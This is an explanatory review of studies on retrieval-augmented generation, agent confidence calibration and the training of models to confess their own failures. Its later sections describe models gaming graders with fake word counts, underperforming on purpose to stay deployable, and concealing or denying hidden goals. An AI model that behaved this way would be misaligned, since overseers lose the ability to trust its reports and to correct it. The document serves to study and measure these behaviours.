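A false passage can pass a sufficiency check easily, because it does contain an answer. A true passage can also mislead if it concerns another year, place or person. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, compared these two cases on 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for insufficient information. Every question comes with three short passages. For the minimum wage in California on January 1, 2015, they would be:

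- a correct passage, which gives the 2015 wage
- an out-of-scope passage, which truthfully gives the wage for January 1, 2016
- a false passage, which presents the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015

The out-of-scope and false passages thus point to the same wrong answer. The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they counted only questions it had answered correctly without a passage, so any switch to the wrong answer is an error that the passage caused.

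| Passages supplied | Chose the wrong answer that the passage supports |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 29.3% |
| False only | 75.4% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | 0.9% |
| False and correct | 21.0% |

Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the errors from out-of-scope passages, because the two don't contradict each other. It helped less against false passages, and its effect depended on the order. The models chose the wrong answer 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did. Both passages followed the question, so the first passage may have had more influence because it came first or because it was closer to the question. Either way, a false page that a search engine ranks at the top could cause errors even if a correct page follows it.

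Two things inflate these rates somewhat. One of the six models, OLMo-2-13B, was misled by 72.8% of the out-of-scope passages, and without it the average for those passages is 20.6%. A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck, in which case the passage did not override anything it knew. To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, Wang and colleagues took a sample of 200 questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. False passages still misled the models 57.9% of the time, and out-of-scope passages 17.6%.

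When asked directly, the models recognized an out-of-scope passage in only 62.4% of cases, although every passage stated its year, place or subject. Even when a model recognized the mismatch, it chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of those questions if it had only the out-of-scope passage.

Wang and colleagues also tried instructing the models to answer only from passages that apply to the question and to abstain otherwise. When the models received only an out-of-scope passage, wrong answers of this kind fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. The instruction prevented about 14 of these errors per 100 questions but also eliminated about 50 right answers. Even when the models received only the correct passage, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

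In August 2026, Setiawan, in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether models can at least abstain when a passage is false. The study used three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and gave them five passages per question in one of four conditions:

- Supportive: all five passages are ones that answer the question, with repeats where necessary.
- Degraded: three of the five answer the question, and two are related passages without the answer.
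- Missing: all five are related passages without the answer.
- Misleading: one passage originally had the answer, but software has replaced it with a plausible wrong one. The other four are related passages without the answer.

In the misleading condition, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn might name Anne Archer instead. The models should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain in the other two. When explicitly told to abstain if the passages lacked the information, they answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition but 41.6% in the misleading one. Asking them to reason first lowered the second figure only to 37.8%.

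Across all five methods that Setiawan tried, the models had 7,980 opportunities to answer in the misleading condition. They mostly abstained, giving only 2,350 answers. Of these answers, 59.6% repeated the planted falsehood, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct despite the passage. The models therefore repeated the falsehood in about 18% of all cases. The 4.3% is weak evidence of whether models abandon what they know, because they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without documents and so usually had no correct memory to abandon.

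Two of the methods compared the passages with the model's memory. In one, the model also answered without documents, and the system abstained if the two answers disagreed. This cut the answer rate in the misleading condition to 13.3%. But when all the passages were good, the system answered only 33.4% of questions, down from 79.3% with the abstention instruction alone. The model's memory was too poor to be used to check its sources. In the other method, a separate small model looked for passages that contradicted the remembered answer. With this method, the system answered about as many questions in the misleading condition, 14.0%, and more when all the passages were good, 54.7%.

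Neither Wang and colleagues nor Setiawan tested a leading model, so their percentages are not estimates for assistants such as Claude Fable 5.2. A leading model knows more and can reason at length about whether two passages agree. It probably still has the same weakness, since GPT-5.5 also adopted a lone false sentence almost every time. Size alone doesn't seem to remove the weakness. Among three Qwen3 models, the share of known answers lost to a false passage rose from 63.7% with 8 billion parameters to 85.4% with 32 billion, though each model had its own set of known answers.

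The effect of instructions is less likely to carry over from small models to leading ones, and an instruction that fails on small models might work well on some leading ones. GPT-5.5 adopted the false sentence 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. DeepSeek V3, a much larger model than any in these two studies, still adopted it 70.8% of the time when given that instruction.

### Medical questions, stage by stage

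A RAG system can give a wrong answer because the search, the choice of evidence or the writing failed, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined the three stages separately in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B answered 200 questions with and without RAG. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of US medical licensing exams. The researchers listed the facts that an adequate answer to each question must contain, 1,924 in all. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements on the answers.

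Retrieval was the first weak point. Each question had 16 retrieved passages, but only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the necessary facts, and 31% of the questions had no passage that did. A search for whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama). GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages available, and Llama cited only 27.4%.

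RAG made the written answers slightly less factual overall. The share of fully factual responses fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop is only 12 responses, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual, so the exact size is uncertain. The omissions are more informative. When retrieval found a necessary fact and Llama cited the passage, its answers included the fact 57.1% of the time, up from 51.9% without RAG. When retrieval missed the fact, the rate fell from 46.7% without RAG to 39.4% with it. Llama left out facts it had mentioned without documents, so poor retrieval can suppress correct knowledge as well as add false information.

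Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the first two stages. A model reasoned about the question and used that reasoning to write a better search query, and a filter trained on the experts' judgements removed irrelevant passages. The table shows how ordinary and repaired RAG changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without documents. The exam questions come from five public tests, and the cases come from a medical journal's series of clinical challenges.

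| Model | Exam questions: ordinary | Exam questions: repaired | Clinical cases: ordinary | Clinical cases: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The repairs helped every model, but the better a model did alone, the less it gained from documents. Of the nine models tested on the exam questions, the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with repaired RAG than with no documents. This is probably because the questions cover established medicine, which strong models already know, so documents add little and can still distract them. The result doesn't extend to new guidelines or a patient's own records, which no model could have learned in training. The repaired RAG also searched a fixed collection of texts, while the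 searches that reduced hallucinations on HalluHard's medical questions covered the live web, and HalluHard also scored citations.

On a sample of clinical cases, 36.3% of the passages the repaired system cited were still irrelevant. In one case, the model's first reasoning pointed to the wrong infection, so the system searched for evidence of that infection and missed the correct diagnosis.

### Binding a model to its sources

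If models ignore or misuse good documents, one remedy is to give them less memorized knowledge to fall back on. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A model trained on this text learns grammar and reasoning but few facts about specific entities. When it is used, software replaces the names in the question and documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

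The researchers trained pairs of small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, that differed only in whether their training text had names. Given Wikipedia passages from a search, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without names answered 44.9% of the questions in one test correctly, compared with 35.7% for the same-sized model trained with names. It also abstained on 19% of questions, compared with 11% for the other model. When the two models could decide whether to search, 13.2% of answers were unsupported for the model trained without names and 21.5% for the one trained with them.

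The model without names can answer almost no factual questions unless it is given documents. In the largest pair, it scored 3.8% without them on a test of simple facts, while its counterpart scored 40.3%. It also has no stored facts to check a passage against, so it could detect that two passages disagree but not that a lone passage gives the wrong birthplace. Cohen and colleagues trained their models on far less text than commercial developers use, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold in a large model.

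A second remedy leaves the weights alone and changes how the system picks each token. An earlier method, context-aware decoding, boosts tokens that become more likely when the documents are present. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, instead compute two sets of probabilities at every step. For one, the model sees the question, the documents and the answer so far. For the other, it sees the same text without the question, so the probabilities show how it would continue from the documents alone. The system multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1:

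**new probability ∝ (probability with question and documents)^(1 − η) × (probability with documents alone)^η**

The weight η is between 0 and 1, and at 0 the system works like ordinary RAG. η increases when the two sets of probabilities disagree and when the retriever rates the documents as relevant. In one biography, η was 0.06 for the word "The" but 0.66 for a year of birth.

Suppose a document gives a birth year as 1947, but the model learned 1974 in training. Given the question and documents, the model assigns 1974 a probability of 60% and 1947 a probability of 30%. Given the documents alone, it assigns them 5% and 80%. With η at 0.5, the score for 1974 is √(0.6 × 0.05) = 0.17 and the score for 1947 is √(0.3 × 0.8) = 0.49, so the system now ranks 1947 higher. This corrects an error if the document is right, but replaces a right answer with a wrong one if 1947 is a misprint for 1974.

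Shihab and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's share of exactly correct answers to one set of search questions from 41.2% to 47.6%. The rate at which the retrieved evidence supported the answers rose from 62.1% to 74.8%, about twice the gain in percentage points. In biographies scored with FActScore, the share of supported facts rose from 71.2% to 84.5%. But the documents and the score both relied on Wikipedia, so a claim that repeated a Wikipedia error would count as supported.

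The method doubles the time per token, from 12.5 to 25 milliseconds. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that it may reproduce incorrect documents, since the retriever's rating measures relevance, not truth. Stronger reliance on documents can also lead a model to misread them. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) found that COIECD, a variant of context-aware decoding, reduced one type of error by 8.6% on average but increased misinterpretations of the context by up to 12.8%.

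The rates from *ClashEval* can be used to estimate roughly when binding a model to its sources is worthwhile. On questions where only the model's memory or only the document is right, a system that always copied the document would never keep a wrong memory, but it would also repeat every false document. It would give more right answers than GPT-4o did only if the document was wrong in fewer than about 23% of these questions. For Claude Opus, which rejected false documents more often, the limit is about 14%.

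## How sure agents are of answers found with tools

A model's stated confidence helps readers catch wrong answers only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Tools reduce the number of wrong answers, but they can also change how confident a model says it is in the ones that remain. Most of the evidence comes from agents, which are models that use tools over several steps before they answer.

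### One small model with search and with code

Xuan and colleagues tested both kinds of tool on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. They ran it in three ways:

- Direct: the model answers from its weights alone.
- Prompted: the model receives instructions for using a tool, but its weights stay the same.
- Trained: the researchers first teach the model to use the tool by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward.

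The tool was search for two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and a Python interpreter for three sets of mathematics problems. AIME is a difficult US school competition, and MATH-500 is an easier set. The model gave a confidence level with each answer, and the researchers averaged these levels over the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups. Each cell below gives the direct, prompted and trained results, in that order.

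| Questions and tool | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 87.9% → 90.1% → 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 85.9% → 91.1% → 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 96.8% → 91.5% → 86.8% |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7% → 5.8% → 19.8% | 96.8% → 90.4% → 87.9% |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 97.1% → 91.3% → 89.0% |

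Training the model to search nearly tripled its accuracy on Natural Questions, but it also became about 7 points more confident in its wrong answers. Training it to use code also raised its accuracy, and made it 8 to 10 points less confident in its wrong answers. The differences between the direct and trained versions were statistically significant. Prompting the model to write code without training it lowered its accuracy on all three sets of problems.

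Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy over all answers, not just the wrong ones. If the direct model was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its calibration error was roughly its confidence when wrong minus its accuracy. On Natural Questions that gives about 72 points, compared with a published error of 53 points for the trained search agent. The trained agent was probably better calibrated on this dataset because its accuracy rose far more than its confidence. On HotpotQA the error hardly changed, at about 67 points for the direct model and 70 for the trained agent.

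Search thus left this model with fewer wrong answers, but the model stated those with more confidence. Code reduced both the number of wrong answers and the confidence in them, though only from a very poor starting point. The trained code agent still stated almost 87% confidence in its wrong AIME 2024 answers, and its calibration error on that test was 69 points.

### Why search might raise confidence

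Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often fails visibly, with a syntax error or a crash, which can signal to the model that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The pages share words with the question, which can look like support, and the model may treat having searched as enough checking.

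The results for prompting fit this explanation. Even before any training, models were more confident in their wrong answers when they used search and less confident when they used code, so training can't be the only cause. Prompting for code also reduced accuracy, so the lower confidence could also come from the model doing worse at the task. But that doesn't explain the trained code agent, which was more accurate than the direct model and less confident when wrong.

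The bigger weakness is that the experiment confounds the tool with the subject, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. Its confidence when wrong started at about 97% in mathematics, which left little room for it to rise, compared with 86% to 88% on factual questions. Using both tools on the same questions would separate these effects, and comparing runs where the code crashed with runs where it didn't would test the proposed cause directly. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, and all the results in the table come from one small model.

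### Larger agents with and without search

OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find but easy to check. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions. It reports that DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% without search to 65% with it, and notes the same trend in BrowseComp's results.

This rise doesn't show that search made DeepSeek-R1 more confident. Its accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6%, and Zhou and colleagues think this was because unreliable pages overrode what the model knew. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, so its confidence fell from about 82% without search to about 73% with it, a smaller drop than in accuracy.

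OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches repeatedly, had the highest accuracy (42.9%) and the lowest calibration error (9%) of the 24 systems tested. All 15 models without search had calibration errors of at least 42%. Search evidently doesn't necessarily make an agent badly calibrated.

Kale (2025) made a closer comparison in *Look It Up*, whose current results date from August 2026. Four models answered 783 questions about facts that predate their training cutoffs, first without search and then with up to two searches per question.

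| Model | Accuracy, without → with search | Calibration error, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% → 84.6% | 0.10 → 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% → 74.7% | 0.14 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% → 90.7% | 0.10 → 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 86.8% | 0.08 → 0.21 |

Kale concludes that search made all four models overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't explain GPT-5's calibration error of 0.17. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time after searching, so even if it had always stated 100% confidence, its calibration error would have been only 0.093. Either GPT-5 stated too little confidence in many right answers, or the calibration figures cover a different set of answers. Kale also counts 131 questions that GPT-5 got wrong after searching, but an accuracy of 90.7% would mean only about 73. The study has the right design, but these inconsistencies make it weak evidence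 about confidence.

The effect may also depend on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped forecasting agents with questions on economics and sport, but was often neutral or harmful in politics, science and technology. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues, in which search improved calibration on general questions.

### The same search tool with different models

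If the type of tool determined calibration, agents with the same search tool should have similar calibration errors. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 830 BrowseComp questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each agent used two search programs, a simple one that matches words and a better one that matches meaning. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

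| Model | Accuracy, simple → better search | Calibration error, simple → better search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5% → 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6% → 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0% → 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% → 10.4% | 57.4% → 59.8% |

With the better search program, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was more than four times as large. Both had the same tool, documents and questions, so the difference must come from the models. The better search program reduced calibration error for most agents, but not for o3 or Qwen3-32B.

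Reading more doesn't necessarily improve an agent's calibration. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents instead of seeing only their beginnings, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, but its calibration error stayed between 54% and 55%. More reasoning reduced the calibration error of OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20B, from 36.3% to 27.8%, but that of the larger gpt-oss-120B stayed at about 40%.

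Current agents are still overconfident on hard questions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LoHoSearch* that the strongest models now exceed 90% accuracy on BrowseComp, so they used software to write 544 harder questions. GPT-5.5 got 34.7% of them right and had a calibration error of 48%. Across all 11 agents, calibration error ranged from 31% to 76%.

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 questions about Korea, giving each the same search tool and at most ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 answered 45.7% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.0%, but GPT-5.5 also had the larger calibration error, at 31.9% against 17.7%. A more accurate agent may therefore be worse at judging how likely its answers are to be right.

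Neither test includes a run without search, so we can't tell from them whether search causes the overconfidence. Some of it may come from how designers choose hard questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 20 wrong. If the designers keep only those 20 questions and the model repeats its answers, it will still state 80% confidence in each but get them all wrong. Zhao and colleagues discarded questions that an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly got right, which would produce a milder version of this effect, at least for similar models.

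Missing confidence scores can also distort the figures. Zhao and colleagues note that some models did not report any, and the grading instruction that Zhou and colleagues adapted from BrowseComp records a missing score as 100%. That rule would make such models look more overconfident than they are.

Large models are not always overconfident on more ordinary questions. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 without tools on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It got 82% to 84% right, and its stated confidence was slightly too low.

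The pattern that Xuan and colleagues found holds only in part. Search agents often overstate their confidence on hard questions, but how much they overstate it depends heavily on the model, and the evidence that search itself increases overconfidence is mixed. The studies of larger agents all concern search, so the finding that code lowers confidence in wrong answers still comes only from the 3-billion-parameter model.

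### Inflated confidence can still rank answers

An agent can overstate its confidence at every level and still be more confident when it is right. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *BrowseConf*, which tested two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, on BrowseComp. At a stated confidence of 90% to 94%, the better model was right only 53% of the time. But answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, while those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average answer.

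Software can use this ranking to decide when to try again. In Ou and colleagues' method, the agent starts over whenever its confidence is below a threshold, up to ten times. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the most confident answer. The method raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1%, with fewer than four attempts per question on average. Taking the most common of ten answers gave 47.5%.

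Ranking answers by confidence also helped with a 2026 model on harder questions. Zhao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16 times on each LoHoSearch question. A single attempt was right 9.3% of the time, and choosing the most confident of the 16 answers raised this to 24.6%. At least one of the 16 was right for 38.3% of the questions, so the most confident answer was often wrong even when another was right.

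Stated confidence thus works like a weak checker. It lets many wrong answers through but still makes retries worthwhile, though it isn't reliable as a probability. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reached the same conclusion with three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and recommends recalibrating the numbers before using them. For example, if past answers at 90% to 94% confidence were right 53% of the time, software could display 53% instead. This would mislead users if their questions were much easier or harder than the past ones.

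### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state more accurate confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Training works as follows:

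1. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1.
3. Software compares the answer with the reference answer.
4. It awards 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the squared gap between *q* and that result, which is the Brier score for a single answer.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely.

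**RLCR reward = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one**

At 90% confidence, the reward is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. Stating 60% gives 0.36, the highest expected reward possible for that answer. In general, a model with a chance *p* of being right does best by stating *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

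Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can reward deliberate errors. The honest 60% answer would score about −0.07 on average under it, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with supplied paragraphs that sometimes lacked the necessary information. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR, which also rewards calibrated confidence, gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. Ordinary training can therefore make calibration worse even when the model has no live search tool. Some of the overconfidence in trained search agents may thus come from their training.

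The improvement comes mainly from the reward. When the researchers prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

### A wider margin for right answers

Xuan and colleagues point out that under RLCR, an answer given with zero confidence earns a reward of 0 whether it is right (1 − 1) or wrong (0 − 0). A model can therefore avoid every penalty by giving wrong answers with no confidence, and in training it may settle for that instead of learning to find the right answer. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter search agent with RLCR, its calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The proof that right answers earn more on average still holds, but it identifies the best behaviour without guaranteeing that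 training will reach it. The incentive to become more accurate is also weak for a model that is rarely right, since raising *p* from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward.

Their alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward, keeps every right answer at least 1 point ahead of every wrong one:

**margin-separated reward = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer, and −β₂q² for a wrong one**

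The two β values set how much confidence matters. The table compares the rewards with both set to 1.

| Reward | Right, 90% confident | Wrong, 90% confident | Right, 0% confident | Wrong, 0% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin-separated | 1.99 | −0.81 | 1 | 0 |

With these values, raising *p* from 10% to 20% adds 0.13 instead of 0.03. Stating the true chance of being right still earns the most, but only because the two β values are equal.

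The margin-separated reward is closely related to RLCR. When its β values are equal, it is RLCR with more weight on being right, multiplied by a constant. Xuan and colleagues also tried RLCR with a third of the usual penalty, which corresponds to setting both β values to 0.5, and got similar results. The 3-billion-parameter agent's calibration error on Natural Questions was 0.307 with the smaller penalty and 0.303 with the margin-separated reward, so the larger weight on right answers seems to matter more than the exact formula.

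Calibration improved most on SimpleQA Verified, which was not used in training. The same agent's calibration error fell by 68%, from 0.610 to 0.192, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.6%. For two other models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, calibration error on this test fell by 63% and 66%. The reductions were smaller on the two sets of questions used for training, between 23% and 59%.

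The agents also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On Natural Questions, the smallest agent's chance of giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 60% to 70%. A standard correction that moves all confidence values towards the middle can't improve this ranking, and it reduced the agent's calibration error only from 0.528 to 0.500.

These agents learned to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Xuan and colleagues then, without further training, connected them to a commercial web search service and repeated the SimpleQA Verified test. The agents trained with the new reward were still better calibrated than the ordinary ones, and accuracy differed by less than one point. But live search made the task much easier. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter agent got 76.2% right with it, compared with 34.8% using the Wikipedia copy. Because the web covers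 these questions so well, the test doesn't show how the agents would judge their answers when web sources are wrong or disagree.

The reward helped the code agent less on hard problems. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024.

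## Whether models report their own errors truthfully

Even an accurate confidence level doesn't show what is wrong with an answer or whether the model did the work it describes. A self-report, a model's own account of what it did, knew or got wrong, could show both. Such reports would limit harm without making the model more accurate. If a model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and reports 30 of those errors, only the other 10 can mislead a reader who takes the reports into account.

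An assistant asked when a bridge opened might state its confidence ("I'm 70% sure it was 1932"), admit ignorance ("I don't know"), or describe an action ("I checked the city archive"). It could state the right confidence without having opened the archive. The claim about the archive is the easiest of the three to check, because the software that runs the model's searches can record them.

### Confessions

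OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own failures. The company tried it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, in these steps:

1. The model answers the user and earns the usual reward for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message then asks it for a report on that answer, called a confession.
3. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
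4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. This score affects only the confession. A model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for the answer and earns another for the admission.

The reward model has no labels for whether the answer followed the instructions, so it has to rely on the evidence in the confession. OpenAI points out that a developer who knew of every violation could penalize them directly and would not need confessions.

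In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which made the letter look correct to the grader. In its confession, it wrote that it had missed the word counts.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were unlike its training data and designed to make it scheme, cheat, break instructions or hallucinate. On average across the tests, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not of failures, so the share of failures that went unreported depends on how often the model failed. It would be 8.8% if the model failed in half of the cases, and 44% if it failed in a tenth of them. OpenAI does say that the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved.

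*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. Another model classified each confession by whether it admitted the bad behaviour as a failure, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed doubt about it, left it out or denied it. Training made a clear admission much more likely when the behaviour had occurred. It had little effect on false confessions, which were rare even before this training.

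Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out its reason, which was to stay below the limit.

Barak and colleagues also work at OpenAI, so this follow-up is not an independent replication. The original experiment used relatively little computation and data, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept.

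### Errors the model does not notice

When the model failed to confess, almost always the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. The method has this limit because the same weights produce both the answer and the confession. If the weights contain the wrong birth year for someone, the model will state that year and then not report it as an error.

A deliberate shortcut is easier for a model to report than a mistake it doesn't notice. Barak and colleagues note that the model can draw on the reasoning and internal activity that produced its answer when it writes its confession. In the letter example, that reasoning already included a doubt about the word counts. When a model confidently misremembers a birth year, there may be no similar sign of a problem for it to draw on.

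Confessions should therefore work better for cheating and skipped instructions than for sincere factual errors, the kind most factuality benchmarks count. Search could help with some of these errors, because a page with the right year, for example, gives the model something to check its answer against. Confessions are also limited by their fixed format. Barak and colleagues write that a model might answer honestly when asked about something, but not reveal what people did not think to ask about.

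### Training on simple mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, asked whether a model that learns to admit simple factual errors will also admit other things. They wrote 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer. In each training example, the model gives one of the answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies truthfully. Each question appears once with each answer, which makes 770 examples. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the truthful replies, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

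The researchers then gave the model long tasks, with instructions to pursue a particular goal and keep it confidential. As a tutor, for example, it had to get the user's email address, and as a travel agent it had to book only American Airlines, although other flights were far cheaper. After 20 to 150 turns, they asked it whether it had a hidden objective.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and in control runs without a secret goal it falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. On three of the four tasks, this share did not fall when the instructions supplied a harmless cover story.

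Whether the model admitted its hidden goals depended heavily on the training examples. When Li and colleagues trained it to admit errors that someone else had written into the conversation, without also training it to make those errors, it no longer revealed any details of its goals. Another experiment used hard questions that the model consistently answered in the same wrong way. Training it to call that answer false, which was correct, mostly eliminated the admissions of hidden goals. Training it to call the answer true, as it apparently believed, restored much of the effect. The habit of admitting errors thus spreads to hidden goals when the model learns to report what it believes, even if the belief is wrong.

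This is good evidence that honesty about one subject can carry over to another. However, the hidden goals were written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat them. It admitted having a goal whether or not it had achieved it, and success rates ranged from 45% to 100%. The test therefore shows that the model could report its instructions, but not that it could report accurately on its own work. A goal acquired in training might be harder for a model to put into words.

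Part of the effect may also come from the model becoming less obedient, since it had to disobey its instructions to confess. In a separate test where system and user instructions conflicted, the model followed the system instructions in 72% of cases before training and 61% after. Li and colleagues think reduced obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

### Honest reports or candid-sounding ones

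Rewarding confessions might teach a model to sound candid instead of being honest. A grader can easily check an admission of a specific fault, but a report of no faults is as hard to check as the answer itself. A model could learn to admit what the grader would notice anyway and leave out the rest, or to present a trivial flaw as the worst one.

Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more. A false denial in the confession might also fool the grader half of the time, but a model that admits the trick can show exactly how it worked. If that evidence convinces the grader more than half of the time, admitting the trick earns more than denying it.

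Grading favors honest admissions only if the grader is more likely to accept an admission than a denial. If the grader would overlook a fault 95% of the time, an honest admission has to convince it more than 95% of the time. A model that cheated on a coding test may be able to do that by quoting its own code, but it may have little evidence for a vague doubt about a date. The condition also becomes harder to meet as models get better at predicting what a grader will miss.

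OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions in the word-count task. During training, the model learned to fool the grader with false counts in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This result gives the argument strong support for tasks like this one, where the grader can easily confirm a fault once the model points it out, and weaker support where faults remain hard to confirm.

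The control runs are also reassuring. A model that had only learned to sound contrite should confess even when it has done nothing wrong, but neither Li and colleagues nor Barak and colleagues found many such false confessions. These runs can't rule out a model that confesses every fault except those nobody can find.

### Choosing one item and describing another

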